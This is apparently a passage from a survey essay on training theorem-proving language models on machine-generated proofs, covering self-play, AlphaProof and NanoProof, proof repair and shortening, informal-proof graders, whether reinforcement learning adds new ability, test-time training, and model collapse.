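In one method, the conjecturer writes a simpler relative of a particular unsolved problem, and the prover attempts it eight times. A language model in a third role, the Guide, scores how relevant the new problem is to the unsolved one and how cleanly it is stated. If the prover succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the conjecturer's reward is (1 − s) multiplied by the Guide's score. The reward is zero if every attempt fails or the problem is among the easiest 30%. A problem that the prover solves once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.875 if the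 Guide's score is 1, but only 0.175 if the score is 0.2.

After 200 rounds on 3,323 problems, a model with 7 billion weights had solved more of them than a related model with 671 billion weights could solve in four attempts each, but the smaller model had trained on these problems and made about 1,600 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems is a fairer comparison. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to both runs and estimate that the new method would level off at a solve rate 7% higher.

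*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) studies when self-play can extend the set of theorems a model can prove. The paper treats two theorems as linked if every prover in a given class has similar success rates on both. The framework suggests that inventing problems helps most when a chain of these links connects the theorems a model can prove to the ones it can't.

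### AlphaProof and training during the test

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used a more elaborate search and a very large set of translated problems. The company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how a version of Gemini translated about a million problems written in ordinary language into formal ones. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove millions of problems over several weeks and trained on each verified proof. Allowing disproofs is useful with automatic translation because a mistranslated statement is often false, and the model can still learn from a correct disproof of it.

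Goedel-Prover writes a whole proof before Lean checks it, while AlphaProof works one tactic at a time. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) presents an open system that closely follows AlphaProof's design. After each tactic, Lean returns the goals that remain. One neural network suggests the next tactics and estimates how much of the proof is left. A tree search uses these estimates to choose which goals to explore.

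When a tactic splits a goal in two, as induction does, the search can work on each part separately. The reward for a finished proof is minus the depth of its tree. Suppose the first tactic creates two goals that take three and five more steps. The proof has nine steps in total, but its depth is six because only the longer branch counts. The reward therefore favours proofs that break a problem into parts.

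The system also spends less time on theorems that it has proved several times in a row and on those it has never proved. This concentrates its work on problems at the edge of its ability, much as STP does, but the system chooses them from an existing collection.

NanoProof solved 50.8% of the miniF2F problems in 16 attempts, with less than one ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's compute. The best provers score much higher, but outsiders can inspect and rerun every stage of NanoProof's training.

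AlphaProof also continued to train during the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. When it couldn't solve a problem, it generated variations, such as special cases or versions with an extra assumption, searched for proofs of them, and trained on those proofs until it could solve the original. This training raises p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, for that problem, whereas repeated sampling leaves p unchanged.

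AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which five of the 609 contestants solved. However, people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days to solve some of them, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. Google DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in November 2025.

### Learning from failed proofs

The basic loop discards failed proofs, even though generating them took compute. But Lean reports where a proof failed and what remained to be proved, and a model can learn to use this information.

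Public collections contain few failed proofs, so Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, made their own by damaging correct ones. They started with about 39,500 proofs and created a dataset called APRIL:

| Change to a correct proof | Failed proofs |
|---|---|
| Replace a theorem with a related one | 154,870 |
| Replace one to three tactics with similar ones | 62,150 |
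| Have a language model rewrite the end of the proof | 24,786 |
| Have a language model rewrite one line | 18,319 |

Researchers built a dataset of 260,125 failed Lean proofs by altering correct ones. For example, they might replace nlinarith, a tactic that can prove some inequalities with squares and products, with linarith, which is meant for linear ones. They kept an altered proof only if Lean rejected it. Each example contains the failed proof, Lean's error message, the unproved goals and the original correct proof. A language model also wrote an explanation of the error and a suggested fix.

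Training on APRIL raised the share of failed test proofs that a model with 4 billion weights repaired in one attempt from 1.1% to 27.4%. Goedel-Prover-V2, with 32 billion weights, repaired 26.8%. The difference is about 11 of the 1,835 test proofs, too few to show that the smaller model is better. Wang and colleagues point out that people normally give Goedel-Prover-V2 several attempts. The test errors come from the same four kinds of change as the training errors, so the trained model may do worse on mistakes that provers make naturally.

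Developers can also record real mistakes. According to *Prover Agent* (2025), the additions in Goedel-Prover-V2 include self-correction with Lean's feedback, better training problems, and averaging several models. It solved 88.1% of miniF2F in 32 attempts, compared with 57.6% for the first version.

*OProver* (2026) makes such corrections central to the loop. In each training example, the input contains the theorem, related proofs that Lean has accepted, the model's last attempt and the error message. The output is the revised proof. OProver's training collection has 6.86 million verified proofs and about 280,000 repair examples. Each new proof also goes into a searchable library, from which the system supplies related proofs for later problems.

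A failed proof may also contain many correct steps. If a proof has 20 tactics and the nineteenth fails, a reward based only on the final result gives it the same score as a proof that failed at the first step. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) tests a method that uses Lean to score individual tactics. The gains over a reward for complete proofs are consistent but small. This may be because Lean can check whether a step is valid but not whether it is useful.

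### Shortening proofs before reuse

Rewarding a model only for correctness does not favor short proofs. The system Seed-Prover, for instance, used 4,357 lines of Lean to prove one problem from the 2025 Olympiad, about 16 times as much text as the ordinary proof. A model trained on such proofs may learn a lot of unnecessary detail.

*ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski et al., 2025) uses expert iteration to train a model to shorten proofs. Training starts with 145,000 machine-generated proofs. For each one, the model writes four simpler versions, and Lean checks them. The shortest correct version becomes a training example if it is at least 20% shorter than the original, and the next round starts from the shortened proofs.

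To shorten a new proof, a simple program first removes tactics that do nothing. The model then writes many shorter versions, and the system keeps the shortest correct one and repeats the process.

The average length of the miniF2F proofs fell from 334 to 75 tokens. On PutnamBench, a collection of undergraduate competition problems, it fell from 1,468 to 811. The average reduction per proof was 87% on miniF2F and 57% on PutnamBench, but the total number of tokens fell by only 78% and 45%, because the longest proofs shrank by the smallest percentages. Some of the shortened proofs took Lean longer to check, usually because the model had replaced a quick argument with a brute-force search.

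Gu and colleagues then tested whether the shorter proofs made better training data by training the same model on the original and shortened proofs of the same problems. The original proofs averaged 147 tokens and the shortened ones 85, or 42% fewer. The model trained on the shortened proofs solved about five more of the 244 problems in miniF2F, a gain of about 2 percentage points. That is weak evidence of a better prover, but training on the shortened proofs also takes less compute, which is an advantage even if the results are only equal.

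Other systems shorten proofs as part of their normal training. STP gives shorter proofs more weight, and NanoProof removes unnecessary steps before it stores a proof. In one NanoProof run, this simplified 59% of the proofs with more than one tactic. NanoProof also renames and reorders the assumptions in stored proofs at random. This gives the model several versions of the same argument and makes it harder for the model to rely on the assumptions' names.

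### Proofs that no program can check

A developer can run a similar loop on informal proofs by using another language model as the grader instead of Lean. The grader lists the gaps in each proof and scores it. The developer can then train on the high-scoring proofs or use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

The grader can be wrong, so some developers also train models to check the grading. *daVinci-Prover* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses training examples of three tasks: writing a proof and assessing it, looking for errors in a proof, and checking whether an earlier assessment was justified, which is called meta-verification. Without meta-verification, a model could learn to report errors that aren't there.

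A grader that agrees with experts on most proofs can still accept more wrong proofs than correct ones, because most attempts at a hard problem are wrong. If 50 of 1,000 proofs are correct, and the grader accepts 90% of the correct proofs and rejects 90% of the wrong ones, it agrees with the experts on 900 proofs. But it accepts 45 correct proofs and 95 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the accepted proofs are wrong.

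The share of accepted proofs that experts also accept is therefore more informative for training than overall agreement. Researchers need to measure it on problems as hard as those in the training set, because it depends on how many of the proofs are correct. If 500 of 1,000 proofs were correct, 90% of the proofs the same grader accepted would be correct.

The grader must also judge how serious an error is. The AI checker found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it examined, so counting every mistake as a failure would leave none of them as training data.

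Even the formal loop relies on a language model to compare translated statements with the originals. Lin and colleagues used a model to produce four verdicts on each translation and discarded the translation if fewer than two were favourable. Bailey and colleagues took 5,000 statements from the resulting collection and removed those that GPT-5 mini classified as impossible to prove because of a translation error, which left 3,323. Some of the rejected statements may have been provable, but the loss of a third suggests that translation errors still cause many wasted proof attempts.

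### The best provers of late 2026

The latest open provers train on records of whole working sessions as well as finished proofs. Zhu and colleagues released one such prover, daVinci-Prover, in November 2026. They used versions of a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to generate most of its 33.7 billion tokens of training data. About a quarter of the data shows how to break a theorem into lemmas, and about a fifth records sessions in which a model edits files, looks up theorems and responds to error messages from Lean. The rest includes comparisons of possible next steps, repairs and graded informal proofs.

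They trained several general models on this collection and then on about 36,000 successful proof sessions. To measure the effect of the large collection, they trained other copies only on the sessions. These figures are for PutnamBench, with eight attempts per problem:

| Model | Sessions only | Collection and sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion weights | 22.3% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion weights | 24.3% | 26.5% |
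| DeepSeek V4 Flash, which wrote the sessions | 39.7% without this training | |

An older model, Qwen3 with 8 billion weights, gained much more, an average of 13.7 percentage points across three other tests. All the Qwen3.5 versions still did worse than the model that wrote their training sessions. In this case, training on machine-generated proofs gave smaller models some of a stronger model's skill, which is useful because they are cheaper to run.

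By late 2026, however, general models in a simple loop could match or beat most specialised provers. In *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a model edits a Lean file, reads the errors and searches for theorems. If the final proof fails, the model summarises what it has learned and continues from the current file, with its weights unchanged. With this loop, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 598 of PutnamBench's 672 problems, or 89%, in one long attempt at each. Comparison with the 39.7% above suggests that more time and a better interface can matter much more than another few billion tokens of training, though the comparison is inexact because the model versions may differ.

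With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of the benchmark's 672 problems. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* had solved all 672 by 25 August 2026, at an average cost of about $74 per problem. About a year and a half earlier, the first Goedel-Prover had solved seven of the 644 problems then in the collection. Axiom Prover ranks first on Lean's public leaderboard for harder formalisation problems.

h1 has also produced new mathematics. Moalla and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 236 formal statements listed as open, and it settled eight of them. OpenAI doesn't publish the full training data of its models, so outsiders can't tell how much of this ability comes from machine-generated proofs.

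### Do laboratories train on their own discoveries?

Google DeepMind has said clearly that AlphaProof trained on its own verified proofs of translated exercises and contest problems. It is much less clear whether any laboratory has used its models' research-level results to train a later model. Open collections contain little research-level mathematics. A language model that classified the statements in OProver's collection by difficulty placed 76% at high-school level or below and only 4.8% at graduate level.

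Research-level proofs would be a small addition to such a collection. The October release had about 156 results with complete Lean certificates after four days, while OProver's collection has 6.86 million proofs. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far longer than a typical proof, but at 30 tokens a line, its 17 million lines would come to about 510 million tokens, or about 1% of the 51.8 billion in OProver's collection. If these proofs are valuable for training, it must be because of their ideas.

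Such a long proof would also have to be split up. Zhu and colleagues divide their training documents into pieces of at most about 32,000 tokens, which would turn the Riemann proof into roughly 16,000 pieces. Training on these one at a time would expose a model to proofs of individual lemmas but never to the whole argument. A digested proof of a few pages might teach the central idea better, even though it would add very few tokens.

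A laboratory can also train models on the record of how its model found a proof, which outsiders usually lack. This record may include abandoned approaches, failed lemmas and corrections, which Wang and colleagues had to create artificially for APRIL. OpenAI published reasoning summaries for only ten of its 372 October results, so the company can learn much more from those results than anyone who has only the finished papers.

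## Does training on machine-generated proofs create new ability?

Expert iteration and reinforcement learning both raise a model's score by training it on its own successful attempts. The model may learn new methods, or it may only become more likely to find solutions it could already reach given many attempts. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, and the answer affects how much a developer can gain from a growing collection of machine-generated proofs.

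The question only makes sense if we limit the number of attempts the model gets. A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so with enough attempts any model would write any proof. We can say that training has created a new ability if, given a realistic number of attempts, say 1,000, the model now solves problems that it would almost never have solved in the same number of attempts before training.

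### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that training only adds reliability, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared open base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On a benchmark called Minerva, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

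These tests check only the final answer, so a base model could succeed by lucky guessing. To rule this out, Yue and colleagues read the base model's arguments for 25 grade-school questions that it had answered correctly, but less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, it had written at least one sound argument.

A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. When allowed up to 64 attempts, the untrained model solved all 29.

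*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, October 2026) compared 20 released models with the models they started from and split each gain into three parts. The trained models finished more answers before reaching the token limit, were right more often when they finished, and solved some problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts. After subtracting cases where the reverse happened, these newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and confirmed this result for only about five of them (3.5%).

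When training helps a model finish within a token limit, the improvement can look like new ability. Yang selected problems on which the trained models had improved under a limit of about 4,000 tokens. At that limit, the trained models solved 68% of these problems and the starting models solved 44%, but the starting models solved 80% when the limit was about 64,000 tokens. All the starting models could already reason at length, largely because they had learned from stronger models, so reinforcement learning may have had less to add.

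### What a pass@k curve can and can't show

If a trained model falls below its base model at large k, training has made some problems harder for it to solve, though it may still have gained new ability on others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why pass@k tends to fall at large k. The training program typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If only one succeeds, the estimated chance of success per attempt is 1/8, and the estimated pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is about 10⁻¹⁵ below 1. More training on that problem can hardly improve its pass@256, but it still makes the model's answers less varied, which can make the model lose rare successes on other problems.

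In one training run, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the 5th and the 20th pass through the training problems, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Because all eight answers were wrong, this training could only make them less likely, which left more probability for other answers.

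Even 256 failed attempts don't show that a model can't solve a problem. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, all 256 fail with probability 77%. The model would then solve about 23% of such problems in a second batch of 256 attempts, without further training.

An increase in pass@k after training is also ambiguous. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on 48,000 mathematics problems. The model's pass@1024 mostly fell in mathematics but rose from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a planning puzzle. The rise could reflect new ability, or training could have made rare successes more frequent. For example, if training raises a model's chance of success per attempt on some problem from 0.05% to 0.2%, its chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts rises from 40% to 87%, even though it could already solve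 the problem occasionally. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) accordingly treats pass@k as only one measure of what a base model can do.

Cheng and colleagues compared a model's strategies before and after training, using a language model to classify each version's 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16. In one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search. This suggests that training added new strategies, but a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

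*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. Training may have created these features, but a feature that the base model already had but rarely used could follow the same pattern.

### Problems the base model never solves

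Longer or better-designed training seems to help most on tasks where the base model is very weak. ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a small model for much longer than usual, reported that this expanded the set of problems the model could solve. Yang compared several models, including its successor, ProRL v2, and attributes that model's entire gain on physics to finishing within the token limit. Both results could be true, since the tasks are different.

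*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives a clearer example, using families of programming problems on which none of the model's attempts passed every test at first. A reward only for complete success would never have been earned, so training first rewarded the share of tests passed, then switched to rewarding only attempts that passed them all. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model still succeeded less than 1% of the time, and then it learned quickly. Lean has no equally natural partial score for a proof, so the first stage would be harder to reproduce in mathematics.

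The distinction between reliability and new ability also becomes less important as proofs get longer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of steps falls exponentially with the chain's length. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time would complete a 50-step proof about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raised its accuracy per step to 95%, it would succeed about once in 13. The model would have learned no new kind of step, but it could now prove a theorem that it almost never could before.

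Getting better at routine algebra would not be enough for a proof that depends on an idea the model almost never tries. The unit distance counterexample, for instance, needed number fields of growing degree, and better algebra would not have led anyone to use them.

### Learning from a stronger model

The result can be different when the proofs come from another model. Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-weight model trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Its pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's throughout, which they took as evidence of new reasoning patterns. A stronger model's answers can contain steps that the smaller model would hardly ever write, and which would therefore rarely appear in its own correct answers.

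A weaker model can therefore learn something new from a published machine proof. The laboratory whose model found the proof has less to gain from training on it, unless that model succeeded only very rarely.

Narozniak, Biau and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling LLM Feedback for Lean Theorem Proving*, let a model learn from its own attempts and a stronger model's advice together. Their method, Feedback Distillation, works as follows:

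1. The model attempts to prove a Lean statement.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the attempt and Lean's response, and writes a few short instructions for a new attempt.
3. A second copy of the model, the teacher, receives these instructions in its input. At each position in the original attempt, it gives a probability for every possible next token.
4. Training moves the first copy's probabilities towards the teacher's, so that it learns to act on the advice without seeing it.

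In one example, the model wrote the symbol π at a point where the teacher gave 98% probability to "Real", the start of Lean's name for the number. Ordinary reinforcement learning would only have marked the whole proof as wrong.

Researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion weights on 10,000 statements and tested it on 256 others. With reinforcement learning alone, the model proved 59% of the test statements. With Feedback Distillation followed by reinforcement learning, it proved 75%, or about 41 more statements. Feedback Distillation also preserved more variety. When the two methods had similar pass@1 (the success rate with one attempt), the model trained with feedback gained more from extra attempts. It also started using new Mathlib lemmas faster during training.

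Some of this gain must come from Claude, which can solve such problems itself. To remove that advantage, Narozniak and colleagues had a frozen copy of the original Qwen model write the advice instead. Adding this stage still gave a higher peak than reinforcement learning alone, so a model can learn something from analysing its own mistakes. But Lean's raw error messages worked better than the model's comments on them.

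### Three distances of transfer

The smallest step beyond the training data is to new problems of the same kind. The 256 held-out Lean statements test this well because they come from the same collection as the training problems but weren't used in training. *LUMOS* (2026) checks for recall more directly by comparing a model's results on problems it has seen with its results on problems it hasn't. After reinforcement learning, a model with 7 billion weights solved 74% of an unseen set of grade-school problems and 67% of the problems from its training data. The sets differ in difficulty, so the seven-point gap means little, but recall can't explain a high score on the unseen set. A fine-tuned version solved 20% of the seen problems and 18% of the unseen ones.

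New problems may also require known skills in new combinations, as most research does. *OMEGA* (2025) tests this by training models separately on each skill in a pair of mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but mostly failed on problems that needed both. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

Models do better if the training problems combine skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two problems so that the answer to the first appears in the second. Training on these pairs raised a 4-billion-weight model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69%. In *Select and Improve* (2026), knowing how to do each calculation wasn't enough, and reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations helped only if the model's earlier training had included some chains of two. If the same holds for proofs, developers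 should train on whole arguments where possible, because isolated lemmas give the model no practice in choosing and connecting them.

Transfer to another field is less predictable. An ideal experiment would train a model only on one field, such as number theory, and test it on another, such as geometry. OMEGA comes closest to this within mathematics, and its results are discouraging. Yang's comparison covers a larger jump, from mathematics to physics. All 20 models had trained on competition mathematics, and for most of them physics made up little or none of the training data. In the 16 cases where the starting model usually finished within the limit used in training, the trained model's physics answers were more reliable by an average of about three percentage points.

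Cheng and colleagues found that training on the same 48,000 mathematics problems moved the scores of Qwen and Google's Gemma in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. They explain this with a simple theory in which training makes successful strategies more likely on all problems the AI treats as similar. Scores then rise on problems that need those strategies and fall on problems that need strategies the training has suppressed.

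The third distance is from formal to informal proof. The main difficulty is separating mathematical skill from fluency in Lean. Before training, the Qwen model in the Feedback Distillation experiment solved only 11% of miniF2F's school and competition problems in Lean, so much of its later gain may have come from learning Lean's names and commands. Learning to write "Real" before "pi" and learning to split an inequality into two easier ones both raise the score in Lean, but only the second would help in a prose proof.

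Narozniak and colleagues report scores only in Lean, so their experiment can't show how much would carry over to prose proofs. A fair test would be to train one copy of a model on Lean proofs and another on prose proofs of the same theorems, then have experts grade both copies' prose proofs of new theorems. The model would also have to know Lean well beforehand, since otherwise the first copy would spend much of its training learning the language.

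### What could a few hundred papers add?

OpenAI's October release contains 722 papers. If they average 40 pages, with 1,000 tokens a page, they total about 29 million tokens, which would be about one millionth of a large model's pretraining corpus of 30 trillion tokens.

The October papers would make up a much larger share of a specialised collection, such as nearly 0.1% of the 33.7 billion tokens behind daVinci-Prover. These estimates could easily be off by a factor of three, but the papers would not be a substantial part of pretraining at any plausible page count.

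A small share of the training data can still have a large effect, because the developer can show the model the same material many times. In a 2023 study of invented biographies, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that a model could memorise a text it had seen in only one wording and still be unable to answer questions about it. Rewording the biographies and changing the order of their sentences largely solved the problem. In a 2024 follow-up, models stored about two bits per weight when they saw each fact 1,000 times, and about half as much when they saw it 100 times.

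By that standard, one paper on one website is very little. For famous results, other people have already written some of the necessary repetition. The unit distance counterexample has a digested proof, Tao's account, several improved bounds and follow-up papers, which all describe the same idea in different words. Most of the October results have nothing comparable, so a developer would have to generate varied descriptions of them. A hundred rewordings of each of the 722 papers would total 2.9 billion tokens, still only 0.01% of the corpus.

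These experiments were about facts. Learning a method may be different, because a model has to recognise when the method applies, and it can practise that only on problems. Developers can derive such problems from a proof. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) describes a Lean system that turns one theorem into many formally distinct variants, then has a teacher model write a complete proof of each. This approach could turn the random chain from Problem 1196 into exercises with other weights, other sets of numbers, or polynomials instead of integers. Solving them would give a model practice in choosing a chain, which it can't learn by reciting the original proof.

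Reinforcement learning can have a large effect with even less material. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which training on a single problem from a competition dataset improved a model's results on the others. I think this is evidence against the view that training creates new ability. One problem can hardly contain the methods needed for all the rest, so most of the gain must have come from ability the model already had.

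### Training on one open problem

A developer can also train a model on its own attempts at the problem it is trying to solve. AlphaProof did this with variants of Olympiad problems. TTT-Discover, built by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, does it for open problems like those AlphaEvolve works on, where a program can score each candidate solution.

At each of 50 steps, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b writes 512 programs that build or improve a candidate. The system scores the results, trains the model on them and saves good candidates as starting points for later attempts. A full run takes 25,600 attempts and costs about $500.

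Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to raise its average reward, but a discovery needs only one excellent candidate. TTT-Discover instead maximises the logarithm of the average of e^(βR), where R is the reward and β controls how strongly the training favours the best attempts. With β = 20, an attempt whose reward is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 7.4 times as much weight. The system adjusts β during the run because a fixed value worked less well.

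One test was Erdős's minimum overlap problem. The aim is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets A and B of equal size so that the most common difference a − b, with a in A and b in B, occurs as few times as possible. For large n this minimum is about cn, and the problem is to find c. The table also includes the peak-density problem on which AlphaEvolve had set a record with an irregular distribution, and the related problem for which its best function had 50,000 steps.

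| Method | Minimum overlap (lower is better) | Peak density (lower is better) | Related problem (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 | 1.50973 | 0.9015 |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 |
| 25,600 separate attempts, no training | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| TTT-Discover | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |

TTT-Discover set records on the first two problems as of January 2026 but not on the third. The improvements are small. On minimum overlap, mathematicians already knew that c is above 0.379005, and the new bound closes less than 3% of the gap between that figure and the best human result. The same model also beat AlphaEvolve on this problem in separate attempts without further training.

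An experiment on code for graphics processors separates the effect of training from that of saving and reusing good candidate programs. The best program from separate attempts took 5,352 microseconds. Reusing candidates without training cut this to 2,061, and adding training cut it to 1,203. The best human program took 1,371. Training without reuse only reduced the time to 5,274. The model seems to learn much more when it can start from programs close to its best so far.

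Yuksekgonul and colleagues wanted to solve one problem at a time and did not test whether the trained model had become better at others. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) reports such a test for a similar system. It trained a model with 1.5 billion weights only on packing circles into a square, then applied that model to other open problems without further training. The trained model's average results were clearly better than the untrained model's, and often as good as those of models trained on the new problem itself. Its best results, which are what count in a search for records, improved only slightly.

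The model may have learned a general skill, such as how to improve a program in small steps, or it may have learned only to produce edits in the required format. A control experiment on another problem makes the second explanation less likely, because a model rewarded only for correct formatting did no better than an untrained one.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Fine-Tuning*, tried to teach this skill on a larger scale. They collected about 156,000 search steps on 371 tasks, all written by a model with 397 billion weights, and trained much smaller models on steps that had improved a score. They reported an average gain of about 10% on 22 held-out tasks, but that figure matches only the largest trained model, which has 9 billion weights. The three smaller models gained between 1.6% and 3.4% in the main comparison. The largest model's average gain would fall to about 4% without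 one circle-packing task, on which it improved by 65%.

The advantage almost disappeared once the models could also train on the test problem. On minimum overlap, an 8-billion-parameter model with the extra practice reached 0.380948, and the same model without it reached 0.380956. On two circle-packing problems, the two models tied.

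## What goes wrong when models train on their own mathematics?

A model's output is an imperfect copy of the data it learned from. If each new model trains on the previous one's output, the imperfections can build up until later models lose much of the original quality and variety, which researchers call model collapse. In mathematics, the risk depends on what else is in the training data and how reliable the proof checking is.

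### A shrinking bell curve

In the simplest case, the model is just a normal distribution, or bell curve, repeatedly refitted to its own samples. Each round draws n = 100 numbers from the current curve and uses their mean and variance to fit the next one. The fitted variance is the numbers' average squared distance from their own mean. By this measure, they lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the curve's true mean, so the fitted variance is too low on average. The expected variance is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/n each round. After 100 rounds, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

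Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. The expected variance then stays at 100% of the original, but the variance in a typical run still shrinks because the random errors multiply. For example, a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99%. With n = 100, the median variance after 100 rounds is about 36% of the original, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average at 100%. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance tends to zero, but that the number of rounds this takes grows roughly in proportion to n. With a million samples per round, ten rounds would make almost no difference.

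In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found a similar decline in a small language model. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement for the whole training set, and fine-tuned the next model on that. Later models produced more of the text that the first model gave a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly.

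### Keeping the original data

Developers rarely throw away their old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares what happens when each round's generated text replaces the old data and when it is added to them. In a simple linear model, replacement adds the same amount of error every round, so the total grows without limit. If the old data stay, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the collection, and the squared error it adds is about 1/i² as large. The total error then stays bounded, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

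Small language models trained on children's stories behaved much as this predicts. Their test error rose when new text replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when the old text remained. Even when the old data remained, however, the error of image models rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from the faces they generated.

Researchers still disagree about how well this remedy works. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse, and *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. The disagreement is partly about definitions. In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. One includes any increase in error, while another requires error to grow without limit. Models trained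 on accumulated data can collapse in the first sense but not the second. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic versions mostly depend on unrealistic assumptions, such as deleting all old data each round, but that losing rare material is a real danger.

Later experiments on language models mostly support this view. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models on mixtures of web text and synthetic text. Web pages rephrased by a model did no harm, and with large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased pages and two-thirds web text reached the same test loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Textbook-style chapters written from scratch by a model gave clearly worse results when used alone. These experiments cover only one generation of models, and the tests left out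 mathematics and code.

*It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained entirely on synthetic text that other models derived from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The version with about 600 million weights scored 0.7 points below a Qwen model of similar size on open-ended tasks, after training on at least 80 times less text. So synthetic text can work well when it carries information from outside the model, in this case from the articles. A proof checker can also supply outside information, by identifying which of the model's attempts are right.

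### What a checker adds

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) tested training on model-generated answers, using the task of computing the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. The model's first answer was accurate to within 1% for 20% of the matrices. When it gave 50 answers per matrix, at least one was accurate for 60% of the matrices, but the answer it rated most likely was accurate for only 19%, so its ratings did not reliably identify the accurate answers. New models trained on 10 million of its unchecked answers did worse than the original model. When a perfect checker selected the training answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

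An imperfect checker can also help. Suppose a share p of the answers is wrong, and the checker accepts a share φ of the right answers and ψ of the wrong ones. Feng and colleagues prove that, for a simple yes-or-no task with unlimited data, the new model becomes completely accurate if

(1 − p)·φ > p·ψ,

which means that the accepted answers contain more right ones than wrong ones. If wrong ones are in the majority, the new model learns the exact opposite of the truth. Proofs are less clear-cut, because two wrong proofs needn't make the same mistake, and a model can learn a bad step from a flawed proof even when most of its training data is sound.

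The same checker can be good enough for easy problems and useless for hard ones. This table assumes that it accepts every right proof and 2% of wrong ones:

| Right proofs per 1,000 attempts | Wrong proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 50 | 19 | 28% |
| 10 | about 20 | 66% |
| 1 | about 20 | 95% |

As a system uses up the easy problems, its new successes become rarer, so a fixed rate of false acceptances eventually becomes unsafe. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) call this the contamination trap in *NOVA*. Repetition makes it worse, because copies of known proofs add nothing to the collection while new wrong proofs still enter it.

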